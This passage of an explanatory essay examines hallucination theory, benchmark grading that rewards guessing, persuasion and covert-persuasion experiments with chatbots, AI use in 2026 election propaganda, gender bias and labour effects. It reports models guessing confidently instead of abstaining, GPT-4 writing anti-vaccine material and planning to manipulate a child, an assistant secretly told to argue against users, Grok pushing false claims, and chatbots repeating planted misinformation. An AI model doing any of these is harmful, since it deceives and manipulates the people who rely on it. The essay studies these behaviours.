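Treating arithmetic errors as hallucinations describes their effect on the user reasonably well, since a wrong total stated with confidence misleads in the same way as a wrong gate. It explains their cause less well. Writing out the steps often corrects a sum, but it can't supply a restaurant's location if the model never learned it. Skipped steps can also have a mundane cause. When Shen and colleagues trained a small model to add numbers of up to ten digits with written working, it dropped digits from longer numbers and stopped after ten steps because it had learned to look for digits in fixed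 positions.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that an answer to even a plain factual question may fail to match the reference list because the list is incomplete. An answer being marked wrong is therefore not enough to show that the model hallucinated, or why.

### A second GPT-4 as checker

GPT-4 could detect some of its own hallucinations. Bubeck described giving a summary to a second instance of the model, which compared it with the original text and immediately spotted anything the first instance had added. He believed that in-context hallucinations "can be fully solved soon". Open-world hallucinations were much harder, and he did not know how to resolve them.

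The difference arises because a checker with the source text has all the evidence it needs, while a second GPT-4 asked about the airport has learned from the same training data as the first. Checking may still help a little, because a model sometimes does better when asked directly whether it knows something than when asked a question that assumes it does. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested this with concepts that do not exist. Its main group of six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3, hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. However, the models that declined most often on fictitious concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

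### Why training produces guesses

Bubeck left open whether hallucination was a fatal flaw of language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the most developed answer so far in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that pretraining leads models to make some false statements even if the training text contains none, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

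The formal argument compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a larger set $E$ of errors. Now give the model a mixture, half of it valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half random errors, and count a statement as "accepted" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "Is It Valid") be the share of the mixture that this rule sorts wrongly, and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model produces an error when it writes freely. Then

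$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

To see why, suppose the rule wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes one of them with probability at least $f$. Suppose the rule also rejects a fraction $g$ of the valid statements. If the model is calibrated, it puts about $g$ of its probability on rejected statements. Valid statements account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, and errors account for the rest. The mixture is half valid statements and half errors, so $f+g$ equals $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

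The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to accepted statements and the probability the training distribution gives them. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

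The bound matters most for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn the regularities of spelling, but it can't infer a birthday from a person's name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The location of one restaurant in one airport is probably such a fact. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. Kalai's group attributes this error to a poor model rather than missing knowledge, which is another reason to distinguish miscalculation from ignorance.

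The proof does not depend on next-word prediction or on transformers, and Kalai and his colleagues remark that people also produce one word at a time. If they are right, GPT-4's way of writing was not the root cause of its factual errors, and a new architecture that learned the same distribution of text would make similar ones. In principle, a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering only the questions that its database and calculator cover and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but its output would no longer match the distribution of its training text.

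### Grading that rewards a guess

Models still guess after the further training that follows pretraining because most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai's group examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

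The group proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p>t$. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

Models are usually graded by accuracy, which hides how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two models on factual questions. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks ahead of the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% correct against 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

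The comparison shows that a model can make far fewer errors, and give nearly as many right answers, by declining to answer more often. It doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading, because the two models differ in other ways. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in attributing part of the problem to other people's tests. Developers also choose what to reward in training, whatever the public benchmarks measure.

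### How a model declines to answer

Anthropic's research on Claude shows how training to admit ignorance can work inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" signals that are active by default when a user asks a question and are suppressed by familiar names. Claude answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signals for Batkin, Claude named a sport seemingly at random.

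The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. The familiar name had weakened the default refusal, but the model did not have the answer. GPT-4's mistake about Sea-Tac could have arisen in the same way, since the airport and the restaurant chain are both familiar. The early version may instead have had little training in declining to answer. Even Claude completed a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball" when it was used as a plain text predictor, without the chat format.

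The explanation is partial. The researchers had to alter the signals strongly to get clear effects, and switching on "unknown name" was not enough to make Claude decline to answer about Jordan.

### Error rates in 2026

Some open-world hallucinations have become rare. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), Vladimir Gubailovsky of the Russian magazine TechInsider reports on a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invent references to papers.

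Obscure facts remain a problem. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks difficult questions in fields such as law, health and business, and Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. When it failed to give the right answer, it almost always refused or answered only in part, so the figure does not mean that 4% of everything it wrote was false.

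Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. That means it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Answering more questions correctly and declining when unsure are separate abilities, much as Kalai's group argued.

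Bubeck's forecast about in-context hallucination has not fully come true. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that checks every document against its sources and gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets all the other criteria. This rule would probably be unnecessary if developers had fully solved the problem.

For simple sums, the remaining difficulty is consistency. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports a best score of 92.4%, by a rival company's model. The test covers more than arithmetic, but the score suggests that even the most reliable model sometimes gets questions wrong that it can usually answer.

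## Misinformation, bias and jobs

Besides GPT-4's unintended errors, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" considered how people might deliberately misuse the model and how it could affect fairness, employment and access to technology. Most of these concerns were already familiar in March 2023. Two months earlier, Fortune had covered tests by NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, in which ChatGPT often produced arguments for debunked claims, such as that COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a long document on the model's risks, had a section on economic impacts. The study's main contribution was to examine these concerns in a stronger model before OpenAI had tuned it to refuse harmful requests.

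### Anti-vaccine messages and the manipulation of a child

In the system card, OpenAI distinguished disinformation, which someone creates to mislead, from misinformation, which misleads unintentionally. Hallucination is a source of misinformation. The two demonstrations in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concerned deliberate deception. GPT-4 produced material for turning people against vaccination in one and worked out how to manipulate a child in the other.

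Both show that the model could write such things on request, but not whether the text would change what anyone believed or did, or how the public version of GPT-4, with its safety tuning, would respond. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) soon reported that the public version had written a paragraph in the voice of a well-known anti-vaccine campaigner, falsely claiming that Pfizer had secretly added an ingredient to its vaccine to hide side effects.

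OpenAI's testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially when paired with a human editor. They added that hallucinations made it less useful to propagandists who need to be reliable.

### How far one conversation can move someone

Researchers have since measured how much conversations with language models change people's opinions, which the study left open. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment up to that time, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, a successor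 to GPT-4, remained a month later.

In this experiment, giving the model personal information increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, although many people had feared messages tailored to each reader's weaknesses. Conversations were more persuasive when they contained more checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

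A model that persuades with a mass of apparent facts might still have an advantage when the facts are on its side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked for that advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. Three of the experiments used GPT-4o, with these average changes in belief on a 100-point scale:

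| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The model was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one, and its ordinary safeguards made no clear difference. Adding a sentence or two to its instructions removed roughly two thirds of the harm and left the benefit almost intact. After a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Another model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes debunking work and found that it became much less effective only when the model was forbidden to use factual evidence and arguments.

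Chatbots can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying information was among the best ways of changing attitudes but the worst of eight ways of getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so a campaign could gain from such a chatbot without changing anyone's views.

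### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Participants in these experiments were paid to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified assistant. A third group had the unmodified assistant and then one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

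The eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert argument would shift the result by about one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added news items and suggested topics to create openings. The covert instructions raised the share of users who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on the people whom the instructions actually reached:

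$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07.$$

This is still only about a fifth of 0.36. The covert conversations typically contained 54 words about the policy, compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained exchange.

A company could push harder than this by training its model to persuade, instead of only instructing it to, and by having it raise politics more often. But users in the covert group already rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a stronger attempt would be commercially risky. The participants also knew they were in a study.

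These results bear mainly on the anti-vaccine demonstration in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They give less reason to fear that a chatbot can quietly change an adult's politics, but they support the fear that it can mislead someone who agrees to a long discussion. They don't test the paper's other demonstration, the manipulation of a child. Velez and colleagues found so little effect partly because adults seldom raise the subject the chatbot was meant to argue about. Children may be more willing to bring up friendships, secrets or other subjects a manipulator would want to discuss.

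### Propaganda and the 2026 midterms

People have used language models to deceive. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, which legitimate outlets published.

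Influence operations have found it harder to reach an audience than to produce content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that AI-generated content did not by itself determine how much engagement an operation got, and that the popularity of the accounts posting it mattered more. OpenAI also found that most posts from a Chinese operation drew little or no observable response. The company can report only on operations it has caught, and it has an interest in describing them as failures. But the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a similar view in an analysis of an influence operation built around a fake research institute. According to the analysis, AI let the operators work in several languages without the usual mistakes, which sped up a known kind of operation but did not wholly transform it.

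Domestic campaigns adopted the technology quickly. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements, worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that the ads failed to win voters over. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images), won the Texas Senate race. His victory is weak evidence that the deepfakes had no effect, because nobody knows what his margin would have been without them.

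An advertisement can also do harm without persuading anyone. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily argues the greater danger is that bad actors can dismiss genuine material as fake. Experiments that measure belief in false claims would not detect this harm.

### Chatbots that repeat other people's lies

Deliberate deception and unintended error can also reinforce each other. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims. The video's makers intended to deceive, but the chatbots repeated the claims by mistake to users who had asked a neutral source.

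Both of the study's demonstrations assumed a user who asks the model to deceive someone else. In the Talarico case, the user was the person deceived. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were also deceived in May 2025. Velez and colleagues recount that it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The demonstrations did not cover outsiders who plant material for chatbots to find, or chatbots that promote a claim to their own users. Political groups now work openly to influence chatbots from outside. Xinhua describes services that advise candidates on how to shape what language models say about them, and quotes one strategist on "campaigning for the AI vote".

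It is less clear how many people this affects. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election. It also reports an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. That is high for a general-purpose tool, but someone given the wrong polling date could miss the chance to vote.

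### He, she, médico and médica

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 for bias by comparing the pronouns it gave to people in various occupations with the actual shares of women and men in those jobs. Unlike the egg-stacking puzzle and the unicorn drawing, this test had outside data to check the answers against. GPT-4 still associated occupations with a gender, a problem researchers had documented in earlier models. The test was a limited measure of harm, because a pronoun in a short text does not show how the model would treat a job applicant.

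Suppose a share $w$ of the people in an occupation are women, and the model writes "she" instead of "he" with probability $q$. If $q=w$, the model's pronouns match the actual proportions. If $q$ is on the same side of one half as $w$ but further from it, the model exaggerates the imbalance. Using each pronoun equally often, or using "they", is a deliberate departure from the actual proportions.

Matching is hard to maintain, even though it sounds neutral. In a hypothetical occupation where 70% of workers are women, a model with $q=0.7$ matches the workforce if it picks pronouns at random in that proportion. If it always writes the likelier token, it writes "she" every time. The model also learns how often words appear together in text, which need not reflect who does the work. Women may make up a larger or smaller share of the engineers in novels and news stories than of the engineers companies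 employ.

The right standard depends on what the user wants. A realistic picture of a hospital's staff should reflect the real gender proportions, but a reference for a particular nurse should use that nurse's pronoun, and the national average is almost no help in choosing it. If the request doesn't specify the gender, the model can use "they" or ask.

The choice is harder to avoid in the study's Portuguese example. A male doctor is a *médico* and a female doctor a *médica*, so a translator of the English word "doctor" normally has to pick one. If the English goes on to mention "her patients", *médico* is a mistake, and a model with the whole sentence in its context has the information to avoid it. McCoy's finding that GPT-4 favours common outputs over correct but rarer ones suggests how the mistake could happen. If the English doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, neither word is wrong.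 Portuguese speakers have traditionally used the masculine form when they don't know the person's gender, so *médico* would follow convention but make female doctors less visible. A good translation tool could offer both words.

Current systems also treat people unequally in cases where the correct standard is clear. Bode and Groome report that in Greene's audit of answers to election questions, accuracy was consistently lower when the question was in Spanish than when it was in English or Chinese. Voting rules are the same in every language, so any gap in accuracy is a defect, and it affects people who may have fewer other places to check.

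### Expertise and employment

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also raised concerns about the value of professional expertise. It reported that GPT-4 was close to human performance on tasks in medicine, law and programming. A model that can do in seconds what a professional spent years learning to do might lower both the value of that training and the number of jobs that require it. A year later, in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*, Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues (2024) expected higher productivity and some new jobs, but thought the gains would be uneven across industries, firm sizes and groups of workers.

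AI's ability to do paid work has since grown very quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the result depends heavily on the model. Even with the best of these, a client would still get worse work than a professional's on most projects, unless a person checked and repaired it.

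Doing more of a task does not always produce more of what customers want. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. If coding takes up a share $s$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding $k$ times as fast while everything else stays the same, releases rise by a factor of

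$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

An increase of 180% means $k=2.8$. Releases then rise by 30% if coding was originally about 36% of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. This is only an illustration, since writing more code is not the same as writing it faster, but it shows why people who do the remaining tasks can stay in demand while a machine writes most of the program.

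Beginners may not benefit from that demand, because they often start by writing routine code. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. It found that after AI tools spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

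Critics mainly object that interest rates rose and technology companies ended a hiring boom in the same period, and both would hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same firms, which controls for anything that affects a whole company equally, but not for a company's decision to stop hiring junior programmers for other reasons. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole US labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. The two findings are compatible, because a sharp fall among a small group of young workers barely shows in national totals. Both also describe the period before agents could complete a large share of freelance projects.

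Recent mathematics gives mixed evidence on the need for expertise. An expert guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but most of OpenAI's results took only a single prompt.

### The "AI divide"

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also raised concern about an "AI divide" between people with access to powerful AI and people without it. An early objection was that AI seemed unlikely to be expensive, except for very demanding uses, and that the unlucky would at worst be slightly behind. The objection has held up well on basic access. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, about one in seven people alive if each user was a different person.

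Chatbot use remains far from universal, even in a rich country. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots. The figure does not separate people who can't use them from people who don't want to, so it doesn't measure unequal access. Capraro and colleagues were concerned about unequal access in schools and health care, where people without access may have little choice about it.

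The divide is clearer among the most capable models. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public with strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic decides who may use the unrestricted abilities because some of them are dangerous, and price has little to do with it.

Wider access to AI also spreads the ability to deceive. In the 2025 persuasion experiment with 19 models, the researchers took a free model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops, and trained a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. No company can withdraw a model that people already have on their own computers.
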